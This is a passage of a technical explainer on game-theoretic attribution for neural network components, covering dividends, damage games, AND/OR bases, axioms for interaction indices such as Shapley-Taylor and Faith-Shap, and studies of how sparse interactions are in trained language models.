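Economists call the damage game the dual of the original. For the toy model, the two games compare as follows.

| Coalition | Score with only these intact | Dividend | Damage from ablating these | Dividend in the damage game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| AB | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| AC | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
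| BC | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ABC | 6 | −6 | 6 | −6 |

Sharing the damage dividends equally gives A and B 3 − 2 = 1 each and C 6 − 2 = 4, as before. But the two lists of dividends share only the −6 for all three components. In the damage game, the redundancy between A and B appears as a dividend of 6 for the pair AB. In the original game, that pair has a dividend of 0, and the redundancy appears only as part of the −6.

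The reason is that the two games measure an interaction against different backgrounds. In the original game, the dividend of AB compares scores with every other component ablated. C is then off, so A and B have no effect and cannot interact. In the damage game, where d is the dividend and N is the set of all players, the comparison takes place with everything else intact:

d(AB) = v(N without A) + v(N without B) − v(N) − v(N without A and B)

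For the toy model this is 6 + 6 − 6 − 0 = 6. One can also convert between the lists directly:

d(T) = (−1)^(|T| + 1) × Σ m(U)

where the sum runs over every coalition U that contains T. The dividend d(AB) is therefore −(0 − 6) = 6. A damage dividend of low order already includes all the higher-order dividends of the original game that involve the same players, which is useful when a researcher can afford to ablate only a few components at a time.

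The formula also reverses the meaning of a pair's sign, so a positive pair means synergy in the original game but redundancy in the damage game. Suppose a head adds 10 to a logit and its backup restores 7 of this when the head is ablated. In the original game the head's dividend is 10, the backup's is 7 and the pair's is −7. In the damage game they are 3, 0 and 7. Triples are harder to interpret. When T contains all the players, its dividend has the same size in both games, but the sign changes only if the number of players is even. The toy model's triple is −6 in both.

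*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* uses both conventions. INT, its interaction between one component and the signals that bypass it, is a pair dividend in the original sense. xINT, its interaction between several ablated components, is a dividend of the damage game. Two redundant heads can therefore have a negative INT and a positive xINT. Comparing interaction scores across papers requires checking whether the underlying scores are for components left intact or ablated, and whether the formula begins with a minus sign.

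### AND gates, OR gates and the two kinds of patching

The two sets of dividends also account for the different results of noising and denoising. For a gate with two parallel inputs and a score of 6, the numbers are:

| Measurement | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from restoring one input (denoising) | 0 | 6 |
| Damage from altering one input (noising) | 6 | 0 |
| Pair dividend, original game | 6 | −6 |
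| Pair dividend, damage game | −6 | 6 |

Denoising one input gives its single-player dividend in the original game. Noising it gives its single-player dividend in the damage game, which equals the denoising result plus the original game's pair dividend. That pair dividend is the interaction that *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* describes as part of noising but not of denoising.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical example of an AND gate in a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. Restoring only the head's output does nothing because the neuron also needs "Peace". Backup heads are their example of an OR gate, although an imperfect one. In the example above, the backup restores 7 out of 10, so noising the main head still causes a damage of 3.

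The match with denoising is exact only for parallel components. In the toy model, where C feeds A and B, denoising corresponds to a third game, and all seven of its dividends are nonzero.

A gap between noising and denoising can come from an AND, an OR, or a component whose effect changes sign. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* cites a medical study with such a sign change, in which alcohol made infection with a stomach bacterium more likely in younger people and less likely in older ones. If A adds 2 to the score when B is off and subtracts 1 when B is on, the pair dividend is −3. Two interchangeable components that each add 3 alone and add 3 together have the same pair dividend. Telling the two cases apart requires the single-player dividends.

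### Two bases for one function

Dividends express a game as a sum of AND terms. Each term adds its dividend if every member of a coalition is present and adds nothing otherwise. Shapley proved in 1953 that every game has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of these all-or-nothing games, which means they form a basis.

OR terms form another basis. An OR term adds its amount to the score if at least one member of its coalition is present. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, prove that every game has exactly one set of OR terms that reproduces all its scores. They illustrate the difference between AND and OR relations with sentences, using words as the players. The words "take", "it" and "easy" mean "calm down" only when all three are present, which is an AND relation. In a review that calls a film "boring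 and disappointing", either word is enough to make the sentiment negative, which is an OR relation.

Those OR terms are the dividends of the damage game, apart from a constant for the empty coalition. The toy model's OR terms are therefore 6 for C, 6 for AB and −6 for ABC. If only A is intact, the terms for AB and ABC are active and cancel, giving the correct score of 0. If A and C are intact, all three terms are active and add up to 6. The AND terms give the same scores. Both lists completely describe the toy model, although the term for C alone is 6 in the OR list and 0 in the AND list.

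The choice of basis can greatly affect how complicated a model looks. Take ten fully redundant paths, any one of which is enough for a score of 6. In the OR basis, a single term for the whole set describes this game. The AND basis requires 1,023 terms, one for each non-empty coalition, with a dividend of 6 for coalitions with an odd number of paths and −6 for those with an even number. The 512 positive and 511 negative dividends add up to 6.

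Leaving out the larger coalitions gives a poor approximation. The dividends of single paths and pairs alone predict a score of 60 − 270 = −210 for the intact model, and adding the triples changes the prediction to 510. Even so, each path's Shapley value is 0.6. If all ten components have to work for the model to score, the counts are reversed, with one AND term and 1,023 OR terms. The number of nonzero interactions therefore depends partly on the basis, which matters for any claim that a network uses only a few of them.

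Real networks probably contain both kinds of relation, so Li and Zhang combine the two bases. They split each score into two parts, describe one with AND terms and the other with OR terms, and look for the split that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of all terms. To shorten the list further, they allow small errors in the scores, for example up to 5 percent of the gap between the intact and fully masked outputs. Without these errors, the method would represent the ten redundant paths with the single OR term, whose absolute value is 6, rather than with the AND terms, whose absolute values sum to 6,138.

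The combined description is not unique, however. In the toy model, the AND terms and the OR terms each have a total absolute value of 18. Taking half of each list also gives 18, and no other mixture gives a lower total. The criterion therefore can't determine whether the model "really" consists of two AND relations with a correction or of an OR relation and a single necessary component. A person looking at the diagram would instead describe it as C AND (A OR B).

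### An identity, not a mechanism

The dividends reproduce the toy model's eight scores exactly, but they would do the same for any eight numbers, including random ones. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, treat interactions as basic patterns of inference that a network has learned. They require that few interactions matter on any one input, that the interactions match the network's output however one masks the input, and that the same interactions recur across similar inputs. The full set of dividends meets the second requirement by algebra alone, so only the other two can provide evidence about the network.

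A zero dividend does not show that components act separately. In the earlier example the score is the product of A's output, 3, and B's output, 2. If ablation replaces these outputs with a and b, the pair dividend is

(3 − a)(2 − b)

Replacing both outputs with zero gives 6. Replacing them with their averages gives 0, because B's average happens to equal its current output. Replacing them with values from the other prompt also gives 0, because A's output doesn't change. The network multiplies the same two numbers in all three cases. Averaging over many reference inputs would make the result depend less on such coincidences, but it would still depend on which inputs one chose.

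A nonzero dividend describes what the model would do under ablation, not necessarily what happens in an ordinary run. In the example above, the backup head has a dividend of 7 in the original game even if it writes nothing to the output while the main head works. The pair's dividend of −7 offsets this, so the total is right, but neither number corresponds to a signal in the intact model.

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) designed a network, HarsanyiNet, whose parts do correspond to dividends. Each internal unit depends on a fixed set of inputs and outputs zero if any of them is masked. The final score is a weighted sum of these units, so each unit contributes to exactly one dividend, and a single run gives the inputs' exact Shapley values. Several units may depend on the same inputs, though, and their dividend includes only the sum of their contributions, so two units with opposite effects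 can cancel. An ordinary transformer's units aren't constrained in this way, so a researcher who finds a large dividend among its heads still has to trace the signals between them to learn how they produce it.

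## What the axioms for interaction indices require and rule out

GPT-2 small's 144 heads have 144 Shapley values and 2¹⁴⁴ dividends. An interaction index is a compromise between the two that scores every group of players up to a maximum order. At order two, these heads get 144 single scores and 10,296 pair scores.

A list of scores that stops at pairs has no entry for the dividends of larger coalitions. In the toy model, leaving out ABC's dividend of −6 makes the scores add up to 12 instead of 6. The indices differ in how they move such dividends into the scores of smaller groups, and axioms are offered to justify these choices.

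### Four axioms and what they leave open

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends the Shapley value's four axioms from single players to groups. In the table, I(S) is the score of group S, k is the maximum order and N is the set of all players.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | If a game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores | For the game av + bw, I(S) is a times its value for v plus b times its value for w |
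| Symmetry | Interchangeable players get equal scores, alone and in matching groups | If v(T ∪ {i}) = v(T ∪ {j}) for every T without i and j, then I(R ∪ {i}) = I(R ∪ {j}) for every such R with fewer than k players |
| Dummy | A player who never changes the score gets 0, and so does every group it belongs to | If v(T ∪ {i}) = v(T) for every T, then I(S) = 0 for every S that contains i |
| Efficiency | The scores of all groups add up to the full score | Σ I(S) = v(N) − v(∅), summed over groups of 1 to k players |

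*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) uses a stronger dummy axiom, under which a player who always adds the same amount gets exactly that amount and has no interactions. This stronger axiom follows from the four axioms above, because a game with such a player is the sum of one game in which that player adds nothing and another in which only that player adds anything.

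At order one, the four axioms leave only the Shapley value. To see why they leave more at order two, start with linearity. Every game is a weighted sum of AND gates, with the dividends as weights, so an index only has to specify how it scores an AND gate. Take one with three members and a score of 1. By the dummy axiom, only its members and groups of its members get credit. By symmetry, each single member gets the same score x and each pair the same score y. Efficiency then requires

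3x + 3y = 1

which has infinitely many solutions. One of them is x = 1/3 and y = 0. In fact, an index that gives every player its Shapley value and every pair 0 satisfies all four axioms in every game. The axioms do not even require an interaction index to report interactions, so each of the indices below needs a further condition.

### Recursion

Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, added a recursive axiom. It defines the interaction of two players as the difference that one makes to the value of the other:

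I({i, j}) = φᵢ(with j always intact) − φᵢ(with j always ablated)

In the toy model, A adds nothing if B is always intact, so its Shapley value is 0. If B is always ablated, A and C form an AND gate and A's Shapley value is 3. The score of the pair AB is the difference, 0 − 3 = −3. If C is always intact, A and B form an OR gate and A's value is 3, and if C is always ablated, A's value is 0. AC therefore scores 3 − 0 = 3, and so does BC. The same rule gives the score of a triple from the scores of pairs, and so on for larger sets.

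If single players get their Shapley values, then linearity, symmetry, dummy and recursion leave exactly one index, the Shapley interaction index. Guillermo Owen had already defined it for pairs in 1972. In terms of dividends,

I(S) = Σ m(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1)

where the sum runs over all coalitions T that contain S, including S itself. For a single player this is the equal division of dividends that gives the Shapley value.

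Starting instead from Banzhaf values gives the Banzhaf interaction index:

I(S) = Σ m(T) / 2^(|T| − |S|)

In the toy model, the Banzhaf interaction index gives single players their Banzhaf values, which are 1.5, 1.5 and 4.5. Its pair scores match those of the Shapley interaction index, because with three players both formulas give each pair half of the triple's dividend.

Neither index satisfies efficiency. The Shapley values alone add up to the full score of 6, so efficiency would require the pair scores to add up to 0, but in the toy model they add up to 3. The excess can be much larger relative to the full score. For an AND gate of n players with a score of 1, Dhamdhere and colleagues calculate that the pair scores of the Shapley interaction index total n/2, which is 5 for ten players. Dividing all scores by a constant can't correct this, since the excess depends on the sizes of the coalitions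 involved.

The Banzhaf indices satisfy a different condition, 2-efficiency, which requires that when two players are merged, the new player's value equals the sum of their separate values. Merging A and B turns the toy model into an AND gate between the merged player and C, each with a Banzhaf value of 3. A and B had Banzhaf values of 1.5 each before the merge, so their total is unchanged. Their Shapley values were 1 each, for a total of 2, but the merged player's is 3. This matters for networks because the boundaries between components are partly conventional. A researcher who treats a pair of heads as a single component changes the pair's total Shapley credit but not its total Banzhaf credit.

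### Keeping the total

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, restore efficiency by leaving the highest-order scores as they are and adjusting the lower ones. They call the result n-Shapley Values, where n is the maximum order. It is also known as n-SII or k-SII. At order two, each player gives up half of every pair score it is part of:

I({i}) = φᵢ − ½ Σ I({i, j})

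In the toy model, C drops from 4 to 4 − ½(3 + 3) = 1. A and B both stay at 1 because each has pair scores of −3 and 3, which cancel. The total is now 6.

At higher orders, the adjustments use the Bernoulli numbers β₀ = 1, β₁ = −1/2, β₂ = 1/6, β₃ = 0, and so on. When the order rises from two to three, each triple's score s enters the list. Each of its three pairs then changes by −s/2 and each of its three members by s/6, which makes −s altogether, so the total stays the same. Written in dividends, the index is

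I(S) = Σ m(T) × Σ (|T| − |S| choose j) βⱼ / (|T| − |S| − j + 1)

where the first sum runs over the coalitions T that contain S and the second over j from 0 to k − |S|.

Dhamdhere and colleagues use an interaction distribution axiom instead. In an AND gate, every group of members that is smaller than both the whole gate and the maximum order must get 0. Dividends that are too large for the list can then go only to groups of exactly k players, and symmetry and efficiency require each such group within the coalition to get an equal share. The resulting Shapley-Taylor index is

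I(S) = m(S) if |S| < k

I(S) = Σ m(T) / (|T| choose k) if |S| = k

The toy model's single scores are 0, because no component does anything alone. The triple's −6 is split equally among the three pairs, so AB gets −2, and AC and BC get 6 − 2 = 4 each.

Tsai and colleagues object that this makes the scores below the top order depend on almost empty coalitions. In their example, eleven people work on a task that requires at least two. A team of two or more earns 1 per person but loses 0.2 for every pair in it. The full team has 55 pairs and earns 11 − 11 = 0, while a team of five earns 3. One person alone earns nothing, so each person's individual Shapley-Taylor score is 0. The pair scores must be equal and add up to 0, so they are also 0. The four common axioms allow this result, although an index that assigns only zeros to this team is hard to defend.

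Their own index, Faith-Shap, gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191. It treats the scores as coefficients for predicting every coalition's value, and it chooses them to minimize the weighted squared error

Σ μ(S) × [v(S) − Σ I(T)]²

where the inner sum runs over all groups T inside S with at most k players. The weight μ(S) is proportional to 1/[(n choose |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)], where n is the number of players, and the fit must be exact for the empty and the full coalition. At order one, this fit is a known way to calculate the Shapley value. Tsai and colleagues prove that, of all indices defined by such a weighted fit, only this one satisfies the four common axioms. Its formula in dividends is longer:

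I(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(k − |S|) × |S|/(k + |S|) × (k choose |S|) × Σ w(T) m(T)

w(T) = (|T| − 1 choose k) / (|T| + k − 1 choose k + |S|)

where the sum runs over coalitions T that contain S and have more than k players. For three players at order two, this moves −1/6 of the triple's dividend to each single player and 1/2 to each pair. The toy model's singles are therefore 1 each, and its pairs are −3, 3 and 3.

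Weighting all coalitions equally and requiring no exact fits produces a Banzhaf version. It satisfies 2-efficiency at the highest order but not efficiency. In the toy model, its pair values are the same, its single values are 1.5 each, and its prediction for the empty coalition is −0.75.

### The same model under each index

| Index at order two | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
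| Dividends without the triple | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Shapley interaction | 1 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 10.5 |
| n-SII | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Faith-Shap | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

C scores 4 in the second row because the single scores are fixed at the Shapley values, which already include C's share of the AC and BC interactions. The pair scores then count those interactions again. Efficiency removes this double count and lowers C to 1. The last row has zeros because the interaction distribution axiom keeps the triple's −6 out of the single scores. Faith-Shap includes part of it in them because that improves the fit.

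All of these scores are weighted sums of dividends. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to compute many indices with one algorithm. At order two, a coalition of t players (t ≥ 2) with a dividend of 1 contributes the following amounts.

| Index | To each member | To each pair of members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/t | 1/(t − 1) | 1 + t/2 |
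| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2^(t − 1) | 1/2^(t − 2) | t²/2^(t − 1) |
| n-SII | 1/t − 1/2 | 1/(t − 1) | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −2(t − 2)/[t(t + 1)] | 6/[t(t + 1)] | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2/[t(t − 1)] | 1 |

For t = 2, the last three rows all give everything to the pair. Bordt and von Luxburg prove more generally that n-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all return the dividends themselves when no coalition larger than the maximum order has a nonzero dividend. Any disagreement between the three indices is therefore a sign that the model has interactions above that order.

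Faith-Shap and n-SII also agree for t = 3, but differ for four or more players. According to *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024), second-order n-SII, like Faith-Shap, minimizes a weighted prediction error, but with slightly different weights.

The negative entries for single members are a drawback. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a model in which three features each add 1 and all three together add a further c. One would expect each feature to score 1 by itself. After correcting the Shapley interaction index for double counting, the single scores are 1 − c/6 (the paper prints 1 − c/3), which is negative when c is above 6, even though no feature ever lowers the output. They criticize the Shapley interaction index for this, but Faith-Shap gives the same 1 − c/6.

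Shapley-Taylor avoids these negative scores but predicts the scores of other coalitions less accurately. In the earlier example, any one of ten redundant paths is enough for a score of 6. At order two, the indices predict the following scores.

| Index | Each path | Each pair | 1 path intact | 5 intact | 9 intact | 10 intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 6 | −1.2 | 6 | 18 | 10.8 | 6 |
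| n-SII | 3.6 | −0.67 | 3.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Faith-Shap | 2.07 | −0.33 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 6 |
| True score | | | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Faith-Shap is the most accurate for five and nine paths, and Shapley-Taylor is exact for one path. All three indices wrongly predict that ablating a single path would raise the score. The efficiency axiom guarantees a correct prediction only for the intact model, whose score an overseer already knows.

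### How much of the network is intact

The pair scores have a simpler interpretation that makes the choice between indices less abstract. For any set T of other players, define the mixed difference of A and B as

Δ(T) = v(T ∪ {A, B}) − v(T ∪ {A}) − v(T ∪ {B}) + v(T)

The mixed difference is the pair dividend with the players in T left intact throughout. In the toy model, it is 0 if C is ablated and −6 if C is intact. If each other player is intact with probability p, the expected mixed difference is −6p. Every second-order pair score is an average of this expected value over p.

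The Shapley interaction index and n-SII weight all values of p equally, which gives −3. Banzhaf uses only p = ½. Faith-Shap uses weights of 6p(1 − p), which are largest for half-intact networks. Shapley-Taylor uses weights of 2(1 − p), which gives −2 and puts the most weight on networks in which nearly everything is ablated. Dhamdhere and colleagues derive the Shapley-Taylor result from a Taylor series of the expected score that starts at p = 0, which is how the index got its name. The ordinary dividend is the value at p = 0, and the damage dividend is the value at p = 1 with its sign reversed.

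An overseer who plans to disable a few heads is working close to p = 1, where Shapley-Taylor has almost no weight. Applying the index to the damage game solves this problem. The single scores are then the damages from ablating each component alone, which in the toy model are 0 for A, 0 for B and 6 for C. The pair scores are 4 for AB and −2 each for AC and BC. The axioms hold in both games, so they give no basis for choosing between them.

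### Three-way XOR

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that one signed number per pair can't describe how players cooperate, whichever index produces it. Their test case is a three-way XOR of random bits, which outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Ablating a bit replaces it with a random one, which makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every coalition therefore scores ½ except the full one, which scores 0 or 1. As a result, all dividends of single players and pairs are 0, and the triple's dividend is ½ if the correct output is 1 and −½ if it is 0.

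The theorem divides the indices into two groups. Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and high-order n-SII give every pair a score of 0, so their pair scores don't show the three-way interaction. The Shapley interaction index and second-order n-SII give every pair ¼ or −¼, so the three-way interaction looks like three pairwise ones.

The formulas confirm the second result, since they give each pair half of the triple's dividend. But the zeros for Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap are correct only if the maximum order is three or more, when the list also includes the triple with its full ½ or −½. At a maximum order of two, efficiency requires the pair and single scores to account for the triple's dividend. Shapley-Taylor then gives each pair a third of it, 1/6 or −1/6, and Faith-Shap gives each pair ¼ or −¼, the same as the Shapley interaction index. The theorem therefore contrasts lists that include triples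 with lists that don't, rather than two kinds of index.

Its criticism of pair scores is still sound. Muschalik and colleagues interpret a positive mixed difference as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. The three bits would then be synergistic on half of all inputs and redundant on the other half, although the model always does the same computation, which requires all three bits. The sign depends only on whether the correct answer is 1 or 0. Aghilar and colleagues limit the theorem to cases like this one, where all dividends are of order three or higher.

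Averaging can also hide an interaction completely. Dhamdhere and colleagues discuss a majority vote, which with three players scores 1 if at least two are intact. The mixed difference for any two players is 1 when the third is ablated, because both are needed, and −1 when the third is intact, because either one is enough. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0 for every pair. Faith-Shap at order two also gives every pair 0 and gives each player 1/3, so it describes the model as purely additive. Shapley-Taylor instead gives each player 0 and each pair 1/3.

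Aghilar and colleagues propose to report extremes instead of averages. They define a player's unique contribution as its smallest gain over all coalitions. Its redundancy is its gain alone minus this minimum, and its synergy is its largest gain minus its gain alone. They measure gains as reductions in squared error, and each XOR bit gets 0, 0 and ½. On the toy model, with the score in place of the error, A, B and C all get 0, 0 and 6, because each adds nothing alone and 6 to the right coalition. The profile therefore fails to distinguish the component that has a substitute from the one that has none.

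Their version for pairs works better because it reports the largest positive and the largest negative mixed difference separately. In the toy model, AB then has a redundancy of 6 and no synergy, while AC and BC each have a synergy of 6 and no redundancy. This matches the description C AND (A OR B). In the majority vote, each pair has a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 1, and the two don't cancel.

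The linearity axiom rules out reporting the extremes of a player's contribution across coalitions, since the maximum of a sum is generally not the sum of the maxima. So does efficiency, because the extremes do not add up to the model's score. If a method drops both axioms to report extremes, a single unusual coalition can determine an extreme, and a sample of coalitions may miss that coalition. Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can make their estimate of a player's unique contribution too high but never too low.

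### Objections to the axioms in explanation

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang argue in *Explainability Is Not a Game* that Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. They construct Boolean classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has a nonzero Shapley value while a relevant one has a value of zero.

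An irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value. A model outputs 1 if X or Y is 1, and 0 otherwise, and the input is X = 1, Y = 0. Knowing X guarantees the output, so Y is irrelevant in that sense. If missing features are random bits, the expected output is ¾ if neither feature is known, 1 if only X is known, ½ if only Y is known, and 1 if both are known. The Shapley values are therefore 3/8 for X and −1/8 for Y.

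One can reply that Y isn't a dummy, because learning that Y = 0 lowers the expected output from ¾ to ½ when X is unknown. The dummy axiom requires an attribution of 0 only for players who never change any score. Negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name, are a comparable case. They may not belong to any minimal set that produces the behavior, but a researcher would still want to see their negative scores.

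Another reply is to change the value function so that v(S) is 1 if the values of the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise. X then gets 1 and Y gets 0. For any classifier, a feature's Shapley value under this function is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant in Marques-Silva and Huang's sense. Their examples are therefore strong evidence against a common value function but not against the axioms.

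Elizabeth Kumar and coauthors raised a related problem in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Researchers can fill in missing features with values that are likely given the known ones, or with values drawn independently of them. The first method can give credit to features the model never uses, and the second creates unrealistic inputs. Bordt and von Luxburg give a simple example in which the model is x₁ + x₂ and the features have correlation ρ. Filling in likely values produces an interaction of −ρ(x₁ + x₂), although the model only adds the features. Independent replacement gives the features their correct values, x₁ and x₂, and no interaction.

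Ablation is a form of independent replacement, so games on components avoid the false credit but not the unrealistic states.

Kumar and coauthors also questioned whether an additive explanation is appropriate for a non-additive model. In the toy model without B, A and C form an AND gate and get 3 each. Adding B as a substitute for A lowers A to 1 and raises C to 4, although neither A nor C has changed. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, since A has become less important, but it is misleading as a description of what A does.

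In a 2021 follow-up, *Shapley residuals*, Kumar and coauthors proposed reporting how much of the game the Shapley values fail to capture, to warn users. A rough version of this for the toy model is the total squared error from predicting each coalition's score by adding up its members' values. The Shapley values 1, 1 and 4 give an error of 24, compared with 0 for the additive model that has the same values. Adding pair scores lowers the toy model's error to 12 with Shapley-Taylor and to 6 with Faith-Shap, and adding the triple lowers it to 0. How well a short list of scores can describe a real network depends on how much of the network's behavior comes from high-order interactions, which has to be measured.

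## Measurements of how many interactions a trained network uses

A full list of dividends is useful only if nearly all of its entries are close to zero, a property called sparsity. Most measurements of sparsity come from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The players in these studies are mostly parts of the input, such as words or image patches, rather than heads or paths. The researchers mask a player by replacing it with a fixed baseline value. The score is usually the log odds of the correct answer, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability the model assigns to that answer.

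### Counts for about ten inputs

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Jie Ren, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported sparsity in small networks for text, images and tables. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) extended the counts to more image classifiers and to networks that recognize 3D shapes. Qihan Ren and colleagues measured interactions in three language models on 1,000 sentences and also proved a theorem about sparsity.

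| Study | Players | Value when masked | Rule for counting a dividend | Number per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jie Ren and colleagues | 8 to 12 words, patches or table columns | Average, then adjusted to increase sparsity | Survives a step-by-step removal of the least useful | 10 to 100 |
| Li and Zhang | Table columns, or 8 to 10 hand-marked parts of an image or shape | Average, zero or the shape's center, depending on the data | Larger than 5% of the largest | 20 to 80 |
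| Qihan Ren and colleagues | 10 words | Fixed baseline | Larger than 5% of the largest | OPT-1.3B: 29, LLaMA-7B: 51, Aquila-7B: 30 |

Ten words have 1,024 dividends, and for LLaMA-7B an average of about 5 percent are salient, meaning large enough to count. The number of salient dividends varies widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 52 for OPT-1.3B, almost twice the mean. Qihan Ren and colleagues discarded sentences for which masking all ten words lowered the score by less than a set amount, so the counts describe predictions that clearly depend on those words.

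The sentences had at least 30 words, and all but ten of them always stayed in place. A dividend that involves three of the ten words and nine background words is therefore counted as an interaction of order three. In the experiment, high-order interactions among the ten words were close to zero, but this does not rule out large ones across the whole sentence.

Newer models use similar numbers of interactions. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models, including Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, usually use 50 to 150 per prompt, counting AND and OR terms together.

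A count alone doesn't show that the salient dividends describe the model well. If the largest dividend is 10, a 5 percent threshold excludes everything below 0.5, which could include 900 dividends of 0.4 each. Jie Ren and colleagues also report how much of the output the retained dividends explain, which is 96 to 99 percent in three of their examples. But their measure uses only the net effect of the omitted dividends. Two omitted dividends of equal size and opposite sign count as no error on the intact input, although masking a word could remove one and leave the other. A stricter test is to compare the scores predicted from the retained dividends with the model's actual scores on every masked input. Lou and colleagues show close matches of this kind for example prompts.

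### Three conditions for sparsity

Qihan Ren and colleagues' theorem concerns how the average score changes as more of the input becomes visible. Let ū(m) be the average score with m of the n variables visible, minus the score with everything masked. The conditions are:

1. No interaction has more than M members, where M is smaller than n. For a smooth function, this holds if all derivatives above order M are zero.
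2. ū(m) never falls as m rises, so the model is on average more confident when it sees more.
3. Confidence doesn't collapse under masking. For some constant p, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)ᵖ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m. With p = 1, hiding half of the visible variables can cost at most half of the average score, and with p = 2 it can cost three quarters.

The proof first limits the sum of the dividends at each order. A random set of m variables contains any given coalition of k variables with probability (m choose k)/(n choose k). If A_k is the sum of all dividends of order k, then

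ū(m) = Σ A_k × (m choose k) / (n choose k)

where k runs from 1 to M. The second condition keeps the left side at or above 0, and the third keeps it at or below mᵖ ū(1). Applying these limits for several values of m restricts the sums A_k. Qihan Ren and colleagues express the result as a bound that grows with n to the power p + δ, where δ depends on the dividends.

The second step goes from sums to counts. Let τ be the threshold for a salient dividend, and let η_k be A_k divided by the sum of the absolute values at order k. Each salient dividend adds at least τ to that sum of absolute values, so

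number of salient dividends of order k ≤ |A_k| / (τ |η_k|)

Suppose the pairs' dividends add up to 10 and the threshold for salience is 0.5. If all the dividends have the same sign, at most 20 pairs can be salient. If positive and negative dividends partly cancel, so that their sum is only a tenth of the sum of their absolute values, the limit rises to 200. Ten variables have only 45 pairs, so a limit of 200 is uninformative for them.

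Such cancellation seems common at high orders. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* that about half of the high-order interactions in image classifiers raise the score and the rest lower it. The theorem is therefore weakest for large coalitions, which are also the most numerous.

On the three language models, the bound averaged 184 to 293 salient dividends, about six to seven times the actual counts. The value of p was around 0.9 to 1.5, and 85 to 90 percent of sentences met the second condition. The sentences that did not meet it averaged 43 to 80 salient dividends, compared with 29 to 51 for those that did, but were still fairly sparse.

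### When the conditions fail, and when they are not enough

In these experiments M was 9 and n was 10, so the first condition excluded only the single coalition of all ten words. With M so close to n, the three conditions don't guarantee sparsity. For example, a model with ten inputs might score 6 if at least one of the first nine is visible and ignore the tenth. No interaction has more than nine members. The average score is 5.4 with one input visible and 6 with two or more, so it never falls as more inputs become visible, and p = 0.16 satisfies the third condition. Yet the model has 511 nonzero dividends, all of the same magnitude. The theorem still holds because δ is about 2 here, and δ keeps rising with more inputs of the same kind. A much smaller M would rule out this example, but then the limit on interaction size would itself account for most of the sparsity, since with M = 3 ten variables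 have only 175 possible interactions.

Sparsity can also occur when the conditions don't hold. A model that scores zero unless all ten inputs are present violates the first and third conditions but has only one nonzero dividend.

Qihan Ren and colleagues list several cases in which the interactions are not sparse. One is a large OR relation, such as recognizing the sky from any of many blue patches. They argue that one could treat this relation as a single concept and remove it before counting. Other cases are periodic functions of the inputs and parity, the task of deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. For parity, they trained a small network on ten-digit strings and found p between 9.9 and 19.7. A p of 10 allows the average score to fall by 65 percent when one of the ten digits is masked, so the third condition hardly limits how far the score can fall.

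### How the procedure affects the count

Random noise in the scores also destroys sparsity. A dividend of order k combines 2ᵏ scores, which multiplies the variance of independent noise by 2ᵏ. At order ten, noise with a standard deviation of 1 percent of the score grows to 32 percent. To prevent this, Qihan Ren and colleagues let each score shift by up to 4 percent of the gap between the intact and fully masked outputs, and chose the shifts that minimized the total size of the dividends. This is reasonable if the small variations are noise. But the shifts can together change a five-word dividend by more than the whole gap, so the procedure could also remove interactions the network does have.

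The number of large dividends also depends on the choice of baseline. Jie Ren and colleagues adjusted their baselines to reduce the total size of the dividends, which produced fewer large ones than using average values did. Taken to an extreme, this would set every baseline to the variable's current value, so masking would change nothing and every dividend would be zero. They prevented this by keeping the baselines close to the averages.

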